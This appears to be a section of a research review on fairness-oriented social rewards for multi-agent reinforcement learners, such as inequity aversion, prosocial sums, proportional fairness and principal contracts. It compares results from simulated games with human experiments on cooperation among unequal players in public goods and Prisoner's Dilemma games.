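Inequity aversion worked only as a self-referenced reward, where being ahead lowers the agent's reward. When inequity aversion is applied to the advantage instead, being ahead only changes how much each score counts. A prosocial sum did at least about as well in the advantage as in the reward.

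### What equal shares cost

The table shows average results from eight runs of Clean Up with five identical agents, each of which could see the whole map.

| Social reward | Apples collected | Poorest agent's apples | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Prosocial sum, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosocial sum, self-referenced advantage | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
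| Inequity aversion, self-referenced reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

The most productive group split into eaters and cleaners. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. The self-referenced inequity-averse agents collected about 12% less, a difference within the margin of error, and each ate about a fifth of the apples. They shared the cleaning almost as evenly, with the two poorest doing 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split.

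Surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better without the true rewards than with them. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards are an obstacle, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that knew the true rewards stopped eating altogether. But self-referenced smoothed rewards have the same flaw, and only the look-ahead corrects it. The look-ahead roughly doubled the number of apples the self-referenced agents collected, so without it they must have collected fewer than the 964 that agents with true rewards collected. The advantage in the table therefore probably comes from the look-ahead and not from hiding the rewards.

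The look-ahead is also fragile. When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, the self-referenced inequity-averse agents collected no apples in Clean Up, although they estimated one another's rewards as accurately as before. Without the look-ahead they collected 111. Adding it to agents that knew the true rewards reduced their harvest from 573 apples to none. These agents had no memory; with memory, the self-referenced ones recovered to about 400. The critic had learned to value positions from the agent's own window, and its predictions were unreliable for windows elsewhere on the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

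The results also depended on group size. With three agents, inequity aversion worked better when agents knew the true rewards, both in total and for the poorest agent. With seven, the self-referenced agents collected about 1,000 apples, compared with 345 for agents that knew the true rewards.

Agents can score high on fairness without concern for others. In Commons Harvest, control agents that ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled achieved the highest Nash welfare. Agents there with a prosocial sum of true rewards collected about three times as many apples as selfish agents, but a single agent ate about 560 of the 657 apples.

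Xu and colleagues also aimed for a fairer division in Clean Up. They trained seven agents with their prosocial sum of logarithms, where α is the weight an agent puts on each of the others. Taking logarithms makes the learning rule divide each agent's gains by the return it expects from an episode. An extra apple for an agent that expects a return of 2 therefore counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20.

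With α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents ate similar numbers. When agents maximised the plain sum of returns, the group collected about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality, was near 0.8 in that group. With logarithms, it stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 for every α tested. The largest harvest came with α = 0.7, when each agent gave its own return somewhat more weight than the others'.

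A fairer objective probably does not always triple the harvest, since in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments the agents that maximised the plain sum of rewards collected the most apples. Training time may explain part of the difference. Mohamed and colleagues trained their agents for five million steps, but Xu and colleagues trained theirs for only 300,000, so those maximising the plain sum may not have had time to learn. Xu and colleagues instead give the explanation that Guo and colleagues gave for problems with fully shared rewards, that agents cannot easily tell which of their actions helped. Dividing by expected returns reduces this problem. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with inequity aversion.

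They describe their agents as heterogeneous, but every agent got the same reward for an apple and could take the same actions. The agents had separate neural networks and started each episode in random positions. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so an agent that started near the apples had a real advantage, but only for that episode. Apples also grew back so quickly that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. The experiment therefore shows that logarithms can prevent identical agents from settling into unequal roles, but it does not test agents that are unequal from the start.

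An older study suggests when preventing specialised roles harms performance. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch a fleeing evader. All three received the same reward for a capture, whoever made it, so this was not a social dilemma. The pursuers still learned to divide the work unevenly. Two drove the evader towards the third, and one pursuer made most of the captures.

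Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if a pursuer's identity gives no information about its share of the captures. They achieved this by giving all the pursuers the same policy. In a milder version, they penalised pursuers for choosing different actions from their teammates in the same situation. As long as the pursuers were at least 0.8 times as fast as the evader, the milder version reduced successful captures little or not at all. Below that speed, strong penalties quickly made the team less successful, because slow pursuers can catch the evader only by taking different roles.

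"Skill" here means the speed of the whole team. All three pursuers were always equally fast, and the proof that identical policies are fair assumes that agents are interchangeable. If one pursuer made more captures because it was faster, the team would score as unfair, since the measure does not separate an agent's identity from its speed. The study is therefore evidence about difficult tasks rather than unequal teammates. It suggests that sharing work, which did little harm in Clean Up, might do more harm in tasks that need specialists.

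### Agents that value apples differently

In a Clean Up test by Mohamed and colleagues, two of the five agents value an apple at 2 and the other three value it at 1. Each agent's reward model applies that agent's own value to everyone who eats an apple, so it mispredicts the rewards of agents with a different value.

Self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents that knew the true rewards, and the total returns were similar. With a prosocial sum, the poorest agent's return was 101 when agents were self-referenced and 1 when they knew the true rewards. The corresponding returns were 224 and 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 and 16 with a weighted sum of an agent's own outcome and the others' average.

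In every group, including those that had access to the true rewards, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

Dividing by value could mean two opposite things. Suppose the five agents have 1,000 apples.

| Division | Apples for each high-value agent | Apples for each other agent | Returns | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
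| Equal apples | 200 | 200 | 400 and 200 | 1,400 |
| Equal returns | 125 | 250 | 250 each | 1,250 |
| Highest total | 500 | 0 | 1,000 and 0 | 2,000 |

Agents that knew the true rewards and had strong inequity aversion should move towards equal returns. Agents with a large enough prosocial weight should move towards the highest total, with the low-value agents doing the cleaning. The agents that knew the true rewards moved slightly towards the highest total, but the results varied too much between runs to establish an effect.

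Self-referenced agents see equal numbers of apples as equality, whatever an apple is worth to each of them, so they had no information that could have led them to divide the apples differently. The agents that knew the true rewards had that information, but Mohamed and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best when all apples were worth the same. For inequity aversion, this meant a weak penalty for being ahead. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether self-reference would mislead agents that otherwise respond to differences in value. A better test would give agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, then check whether the high-value agents eat less.

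Self-reference always keeps an agent's own reward and its comparisons in the same units, a useful property that the study does not discuss. If an agent's rewards are three times as large as another's, so are its estimates of what everyone else receives. In the unequal version of Coins used by Demir and colleagues, the high-reward agent gains 1.5 by taking the other's coin, and the other loses 1. Using its own reward model, however, the high-reward agent would estimate that loss as 3. The gap between the two rewards would then be three times its gain, as it is between equal agents, so no agent-specific weight would be necessary. This assumes that the agent can recognise the loss from what it observes, and nobody has tested it.

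Differences in ability would be harder to handle. Suppose an agent that collects apples quickly uses the look-ahead to judge how well off a slower agent is. The quick agent's critic predicts what the quick agent would earn from the slower agent's position, which is more than the slower agent will earn. The quick agent would then overestimate how well off the slower agent is and, if it is averse to being ahead, would do less to help it.

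### Hidden differences in skill

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, leave unequal agents selfish and change what they are paid. They add another player, called the principal, that collects whatever the agents produce and gives part of it back. Each agent i has a hidden skill θᵢ that multiplies its reward. At every step the principal offers all agents the same share s. An agent that accepts receives

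s · θᵢrᵢ − c

where c is the cost of acting. The principal keeps the remaining (1 − s) · θᵢrᵢ. In the fair version, it maximises its income minus λ times the variance of everybody's accumulated wealth, including its own. This is an outside incentive and not a social reward, because no agent's objective includes how the others are doing.

The principal can narrow the skilled agent's lead even though it pays both agents the same share, because it can change that share at every step. It can pay a high share when the less skilled agent is likely to collect something and a low share when the more skilled one is. It sets the share before it knows what the agents will collect, so it must learn to predict this from the state of the game. The principal learns more slowly than the agents. If it adapted faster, it could cut the share to zero before the agents had learned to refuse bad offers, and they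 would then have no reason to take part.

Tłuczek and colleagues tested this with two agents in a version of Coins. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 and a coin of the other colour is worth 0.2, and these values are then multiplied by skill. The table gives averages over five runs. Equality is 1 if all parties have the same wealth, and the first row covers only the agents.

| Arrangement | Total wealth | Equality | Poorest party |
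|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
| Principal always pays two thirds | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Principal maximises its own income | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Principal penalises unequal wealth (λ = 1) | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The fair principal achieved almost perfect equality without reducing total wealth. But the principal counts as one of the three parties and ended up with about a third of the wealth. It took from both agents, more from the richer one, and left each with about 15. Without a principal, even the poorer agent had 18. A principal that redistributed everything could in theory have left both with about 22, but Tłuczek and colleagues did not test one.

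Their other game, Gather-Trade-Build, gave weaker evidence. Two agents collect materials, trade them and build houses, and the more skilled agent earns more for a house. With the most successful penalty (λ = 0.1), total wealth was 306, compared with 181 for the fixed share and 171 with no principal. However, the results varied widely between runs. Equality was 0.913, slightly lower than with the fixed share. With a penalty ten times as strong, total wealth fell to 152.

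The variance term also does not distinguish whether an agent is poor because it lacks skill or because it makes little effort. A principal that compensates for lack of skill may therefore also reward lack of effort, although it gives nothing to an agent that produces nothing.

### Language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have trained language models on a social reward and measured what happens when one of them consistently earns more than another. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the closest training method. Some of its agents are copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 1. In one game, they played with agents trained to cooperate selectively. The selective agents cooperated with them and avoided being exploited by selfishly trained agents.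 This comparison does not test how inequality changes the effect of a social reward.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varies inequality, but it uses inequity aversion to describe the models' behaviour, not to train them. When two agents' valuations differed only slightly, they acted alike, and one refrained from the action that would have benefited it most. When the difference was large, both acted almost entirely in their own interest. This sudden change resembles the prison game, where mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium once the gap passes a certain size. But the models had no fixed social reward, so the mechanism may be different.

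Other studies contain only one of the two elements. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave language models endowments of $20, $50 and $80 in a public goods game, but no social reward. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) conditions models on a social value orientation instead of rewarding them for acting on one.

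### What each correction has to know

The corrections differ in what they need to know about the agents and in what they take for granted.

| Correction | What it must know | What it assumes | Inequality tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation with agent-specific weights | Agents' rewards and past ranges, and a suitable weight for each type | Agents' past ranges are comparable | Payoff scale, powers |
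| Self-referenced preferences | Everyone's observations and actions | The same events matter to everyone | Value of an apple |
| Proportional fairness | Everyone's expected return | Returns are positive | None |
| Equal-wealth contracts | What each agent produces and owns | Somebody can collect and pay out rewards | Skill |
| Team fairness | Which agents should have equal shares | Agents are equally able | None |

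Agents can still need a lot of information when rewards are hidden. Mohamed and colleagues give every agent a complete record of what the others see and do, which may be harder to obtain outside a simulation than a single number for how well each is doing. The method of Tłuczek and colleagues needs no estimate of skill, but it does require a principal with access to everybody's earnings and the power to redistribute them.

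These differences matter when a designer does not know why an agent is poor. Suppose one of five agents earns half as much as each of the others. If it eats as many apples as they do but each is worth half as much to it, self-referenced agents measure no gap. Logarithms and range normalisation also cancel the difference, as long as the lowest reward is zero for everyone. A principal that equalises wealth, however, would try to compensate the agent.

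If the agent instead eats half as many apples because it is slow, self-referenced agents see that it is behind. With logarithms, an extra apple for it counts twice as much as one for any other agent. Range normalisation may hide the gap, as it can between fast and slow learners. A principal that considers only wealth would treat this agent the same as the one whose apples are worth less.

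## Experiments with people: cooperation and fairness among unequals

Designing any social reward for unequal agents requires choosing what to compare, such as raw rewards, each agent's position within its own range, or total wealth. People make a similar choice when they share costs with somebody richer or more able. Experimenters can observe which comparison people seem to use and whether those who are behind defect, as inequity aversion predicts.

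### Unequal payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain by defecting, but one earns more than the other from the same pattern of play. In *Asymmetry of Payoff Structure and Cooperative Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Sheposh and Gallo (1973) compared symmetric and asymmetric games, each with two sets of payoffs, and predicted that people would cooperate less in the asymmetric ones.

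*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2006) found that players cooperated significantly less in an asymmetric game than in symmetric ones. Pairs played together for 40 rounds. One symmetric game had high payoffs and another had low payoffs, and the asymmetric game combined them by giving one player the high payoffs and the other the low ones. Long runs of mutual cooperation were extremely rare in the asymmetric game. The player with low payoffs was more likely to defect after both had cooperated, while the player with high payoffs more often started cooperation.

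Inequity aversion produces the same pattern in the prison game, where the prisoner with a record defects and the other cooperates. A player with low payoffs is still behind after mutual cooperation and can catch up by defecting. But the result does not prove that people dislike being behind, because the player with low payoffs may instead have expected the partner, who had more money at stake, to put up with an occasional defection.

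The order of moves also matters. In the sequential games of *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people cooperated most when the disadvantaged player moved first. Inequity aversion could explain this too. If the poorer player has already cooperated, the richer one would only increase its lead by defecting. But if the richer player has already cooperated, the poorer one can reduce the gap by defecting.

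### Aligned and misaligned inequality

Players in the public goods game described at the start can differ in both endowment and productivity. Inequality is aligned if the more productive player has the larger endowment, and misaligned if the less productive player does.

Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and randomly assigned pairs to five versions of the game, and 203 pairs finished. They played at least 20 rounds, knew each other's endowment and productivity, and saw each other's contribution after every round.

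Theory suggests that these versions differ in how easily selfish players can sustain cooperation. Suppose each player contributes everything until the other fails to, and then contributes nothing. By withholding its endowment from now on, player i gains (1 − rᵢ/2)eᵢ in every round, including this one. From the next round on, it also loses rⱼeⱼ/2 per round, its share of what the other would have produced. Cooperation can last only if the chance δ of another round satisfies, for both players,

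δ ≥ (2 − rᵢ)eᵢ / (rⱼeⱼ)

The table applies this condition to the five versions. The surplus is the amount by which total payoffs exceed total endowments when both players contribute everything.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Surplus | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 60% | 0.37 |
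| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 45% | None |

Aligned inequality allows the largest surplus and requires the least patience. The more productive player gains little from each unit it withholds, so it has only a weak incentive to withhold even when its endowment is large. Under misaligned inequality, the richer player gains 26.25 per round by withholding everything and loses only 23.75 per round once the other player stops contributing, so it won't contribute everything however likely future rounds are.

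The results broadly followed these predictions. Pairs generated the largest surplus under aligned inequality and contributed much less under misaligned inequality. According to Hübner and colleagues, people in that experiment cooperated about 73% of the time both under aligned inequality and when only productivities differed. Aligned pairs therefore produced more than pairs who differed only in productivity mainly because the more productive partner held more of the money.

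Kölle and colleagues' model of inequity-averse teams also implies that the abler agent should be given more, but the condition above implies the same without assuming any concern for fairness.

In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison with 550 students in Beijing. Each pair had a total endowment of 48, split either equally or 36 to 12. Pairs contributed about 70% of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivities and aligned inequality. They contributed significantly less when only endowments differed, and the least, about 55%, under misaligned inequality. Both players contributed their full endowments in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality but in only 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

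In all three versions with unequal endowments, the richer player gave more money but a smaller share of their endowment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, by contrast, the disadvantaged player defected more. Whether advantaged or disadvantaged players cooperate less may depend on where the advantage comes from. With unequal endowments and equal productivities of 1.6, a player with 36 gains 7.2 by withholding everything and a player with 12 gains 2.4, so the richer player is more tempted. The poorer player also has less to withhold in retaliation.

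The results also depended on group size. In groups of four, with two players of each type, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang found similar contributions under equality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality still produced the largest surplus, but the difference between 70% and 55% applies only to pairs.

### How much inequality is best

If productive players should have more, a planner must decide how much more. Hübner and colleagues answer this mathematically for two goals. The first is resilience, where players can sustain cooperation at the lowest possible δ, and the second is efficiency, where the group earns as much as possible for a given δ.

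With two players, the most resilient ratio of endowments is

e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁))]

For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, this gives the more productive player about 69% of the total. With this split, both players need the same δ to keep cooperating, about 0.17. Moving money from one player to the other would raise the δ needed by the player who loses money.

The most efficient split gives the productive player as much as possible without tempting it to defect:

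e₁ = δr₂ / (2 − r₁ + δr₂)

where the total endowment is 1. If δ is 0.5, the productive player gets about 87%. The surplus rises from 71% to 82%, but cooperation would no longer be sustainable if δ fell even slightly. Hübner and colleagues prove that the efficient split is always more unequal than the resilient one, unless productivities are equal or δ is already at its minimum, in which case the same split can serve both goals.

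They also simulated learners that compared their current strategy with random alternatives and occasionally made mistakes. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the group earned most when the more productive player had 79% of the endowment, which lies between the two theoretical answers. Noisier learning generally favoured a more equal split.

The same reasoning can lead to excluding a player. In a simulated game with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the group earned most when the least productive player had no endowment. That player would still receive a third of the public good, but its income would depend entirely on the other two. But if the group grows while productivities stay the same, the most resilient split approaches equal endowments.

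### When contributions must reach a threshold

The advantage of aligned inequality depends on each contribution producing a proportional return. In a threshold game, players receive a fixed reward if their combined contributions, weighted by productivity, reach a target, and nothing from the public good otherwise. They therefore have to agree on how much each of them will contribute.

Suppose two equally productive players have endowments of 36 and 12. To succeed, they must contribute 24 between them, and each then receives 20. These numbers match one version of the game in Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's study. The players could reasonably divide the contribution in at least three ways. In each pair of numbers, the richer player comes first.

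| Standard | Contributions | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12, 12 | 44, 20 |
| Equal shares of endowment | 18, 6 | 38, 26 |
| Equal final payoffs | 24, 0 | 32, 32 |

If both players give equal amounts, the poorer player gives everything it has. For their payoffs to be equal, the richer player must pay the whole cost and end up with 32, although it could keep 36 by giving nothing. A selfish player would refuse, while an inequity-averse one would accept if its β were at least 1/6. If both players had 24, each would give 12 under all three standards.

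In *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) tested a game of this kind with 558 participants. Pairs played 20 rounds, then everyone changed roles and played another 20 with a new partner. One player had two or three times the other's endowment or productivity. The target was always what the pair would produce if both gave half their endowment.

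Groups reached the target in about 90% of rounds when the players were equal or differed only in productivity. They did worse when endowments differed, and about as badly at a ratio of two to one as at three to one. Those groups usually failed because the richer player, or both players, gave less than half of their endowment. Success rates rose over time in every version as players learned to coordinate.

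Players with unequal productivities coordinated well but contributed more than they needed to. A player three times as productive as their partner could reach the target alone by giving two thirds of their endowment, a third less than the pair would give in total if each gave half. People usually contributed equal amounts instead, which lowered their total payoff but avoided having one player contribute everything.

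Wang, Hilbe and Zhang found that in threshold games, pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often and earned a smaller surplus than equal pairs, whether or not the richer player was more productive. Coordination was hardest in the early rounds, but in groups of four the difficulty lasted throughout the game. A designer who doesn't know how agents' work combines therefore cannot assume that giving more resources to abler agents will help.

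### What people call fair

Wang, Couto and colleagues asked their participants which contributions would be fair, and by far the most common answer was that everyone should contribute the same share of their endowment. But when endowments were unequal, only about a quarter of groups settled on equal shares. Others gave equal amounts, something in between, or nothing.

Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2023), in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, measured the opinions of outsiders separately from the behaviour of people with money at stake. They asked 100 people who did not play what each player ought to contribute. Another 192 people played for 15 rounds in groups of four. The two members of each group who did best in an encryption task received the larger endowments, so the inequality was partly earned. Endowments were 25 and 15 under weak inequality,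 and 30 and 10 under strong inequality.

At both levels of inequality, the outsiders favoured each player giving the same share of their endowment, typically about half. One question was what a player with 25 should give if a player with 15 had given 9. Giving the same amount would mean giving 9, and giving the same share would mean giving 15. Equal payoffs would require giving 19, so that each player kept 6.

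In the game, two players of one type contributed first, and the two players of the other type saw those contributions before making their own. Under weak inequality, rich players who moved second tended to match the amount the poor had given, while poor players who moved second tended to match the share the rich had given. Each type followed the standard that required less from it. Under strong inequality this difference disappeared, and contributions no longer followed a clear pattern.

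Average contributions were 9.0 under weak inequality and 5.1 under strong inequality, although the average endowment was 20 in both cases. Rich players gave less under strong inequality, 6.3 compared with 10.2, although they had more to give. Hariskos and colleagues link the decline to the loss of a shared contribution rule. The experiment shows that greater inequality reduced cooperation, but the researchers did not vary disagreement about fairness separately, so it does not show that disagreement was the cause.

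### A direct test of inequity aversion

*Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods* (Buckley and Croson, 2006) tested what inequity aversion predicts about rich and poor contributors. Nine groups of four played for ten rounds. In each group, two people received 50 tokens per round and two received 25. Each member got back half a token's worth for every token contributed by anyone in the group.

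Since everyone received the same amount from the public good, equal payoffs required each player to keep the same number of tokens. If the poor gave 10 tokens (40% of theirs), the rich would have to give 35 (70%). Buckley and Croson therefore derived the prediction that the rich would give a larger share. Instead, rich and poor gave about the same number of tokens, so the share the poor gave was about 11 percentage points larger. Payoffs in a round still differed by about 25 tokens' worth.

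The poor players' contributions are especially hard to reconcile with aversion to being behind. A poor player who gave a token lost half a token while every other member gained half a token, so the poor player fell a full token further behind each rich player. A strong aversion to being behind (a high α) should have stopped such contributions.

Buckley and Croson suggest that people want to contribute their fair share, which they define as a quarter of the group's total. They found that people who had given less than this tended to give more in the next round, and those who had given more tended to give less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who happens to give unusually little in one round will probably give more in the next even if they aren't aiming for a fair share. The pattern also fits reciprocity, as they acknowledge, and nine groups is a small sample.

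People applied different standards of fairness in different experiments. They often gave equal amounts when one endowment was twice the other, moved towards equal shares in some settings, and mostly described equal shares as fair. When endowments were unequal, people's behaviour did not typically produce equal payoffs, the standard built into inequity aversion.

### Translating the standards into social rewards

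Each standard compares agents on a different measure. Inequity aversion compares their raw rewards, so it favours equal final payoffs. The equal-amounts standard compares how much agents give, regardless of their means or rewards. The equal-shares standard compares how much they give relative to what they could have given.

This last comparison resembles range normalisation, since both use a scale specific to each agent. But range normalisation applies the scale to rewards, which can give quite different results. In the version of Hauser and colleagues' game with endowments of 75 and 25 and equal productivities of 1.6, each player earns 80 if both give everything, which satisfies both equal shares and equal payoffs. The richer player's possible payoffs run from 60 to 95, so 80 is 0.57 of the way up its range. The poorer player's run from 20 to 85, so 80 is 0.92 of the way up. Normalised inequity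 aversion would therefore penalise the poorer player for being ahead, even though both cooperated fully and earned the same.

The ranges differ because the poorer player depends more on what the other gives. This difference is not only one of level and scale, so range normalisation cannot correct it. To reward equal shares, a designer would have to compare contributions as fractions of endowments. That is simple when agents contribute money, but in a game like Harvest the designer would first have to define how much restraint each agent could have shown.

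Another possibility is to change whom agents compare themselves with. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013), in *Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods*, studied 228 people in groups of four. Everyone had an endowment of 20 points, but the benefits from contributions were equal in some groups and unequal in others. In the equal version, each member received 0.4 points for every point anyone contributed. In the unequal version, two members received 0.5 and two received 0.3. If everyone compared payoffs with everyone else, equal payoffs would require those with the higher return to give 7/3 times as much as the others.

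Fischbacher and colleagues asked people to make an ordinary contribution and also to say how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Ordinary contributions averaged 8.4 with equal returns and 6.6 with unequal ones. When people could base their contributions on what the others gave, the averages were 5.8 and 5.7, which did not differ significantly. Inequality therefore seems to have reduced contributions mainly by making people expect less from the others.

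Individuals also differed in how they reacted when returns became unequal. Of those who gave more when others gave more, about a third did not change their behaviour. Another 17% gave more when they had the high return and less when they had the low one. Inequity aversion could explain both groups if the first compared themselves with the member who had the same return and the second with members who had a different one.

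A designer could likewise have each agent compare itself only with agents of its own type. Permanent differences between types would then create no penalty, and normalisation would be unnecessary. But the social reward would also not penalise one type for exploiting another, as when all the agents with wider beams in Harvest fire at the rest.

### From people to designed agents

In the linear games of Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, people in either role gave more after their partner had given more, a habit that a fixed social reward does not include. The researchers could not reproduce the high contributions with a model of fairness alone. Their more successful model combined reciprocity with a penalty for unequal contributions, and in the linear games the best-fitting version penalised only unequal shares.

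The size of that penalty suggests why fairness alone was not enough. The penalty was 14 for a difference of 100 percentage points in the shares contributed. With equal endowments of 24 and productivities of 1.6, a player gained only 4.8 by withholding everything, so it did best to match its partner. But players also match when both give nothing, so the penalty makes contributions equal but not necessarily high, much as an equal target ratio did for the identical agents in McKee and colleagues' experiments. Reciprocity can help raise contributions because each player then has a reason to give more if the other will follow.

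Trained agents can learn to reciprocate, but perhaps not under every social reward. An agent with a large prosocial weight, for example, may cooperate whatever the others do. The human experiments cannot show which social reward would lead a learner to reciprocate, because the researchers did not assign participants an α, a β or a prosocial weight. Researchers can only infer such weights from choices, and different weights may fit the same choices equally well. In the threshold games, many combinations of penalties for unequal amounts and unequal shares fit the data about equally well.

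The case for aligned inequality in linear games depends less on human habits. Hauser and colleagues had predicted its advantage by simulating selfish learners that remembered only the previous round. The simulations and the human results agreed, which makes it more plausible that designed agents would benefit too, at least when they interact repeatedly and know enough to respond to one another. Participants knew everyone's endowment and productivity, but a deep reinforcement learner may have to discover its own abilities while the other agents are still changing.

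In threshold games, by contrast, people's prior expectations seem to have decided the outcome. Wang, Couto and colleagues simulated a population in which successful contributions become more common over time. When every possible contribution was equally common at the start, the simulated players ended up contributing nothing, both under full equality and with unequal endowments. With unequal productivities, only the more productive player contributed. When the simulation instead started from what people had done in their first round, it correctly predicted the most common outcome in all five versions. Artificial agents that start with random behaviour may therefore settle on a different division of contributions from the one people would choose, even with the same payoffs. A designer who wants the human outcome may have to give the agents a convention to start from as well as a reward.
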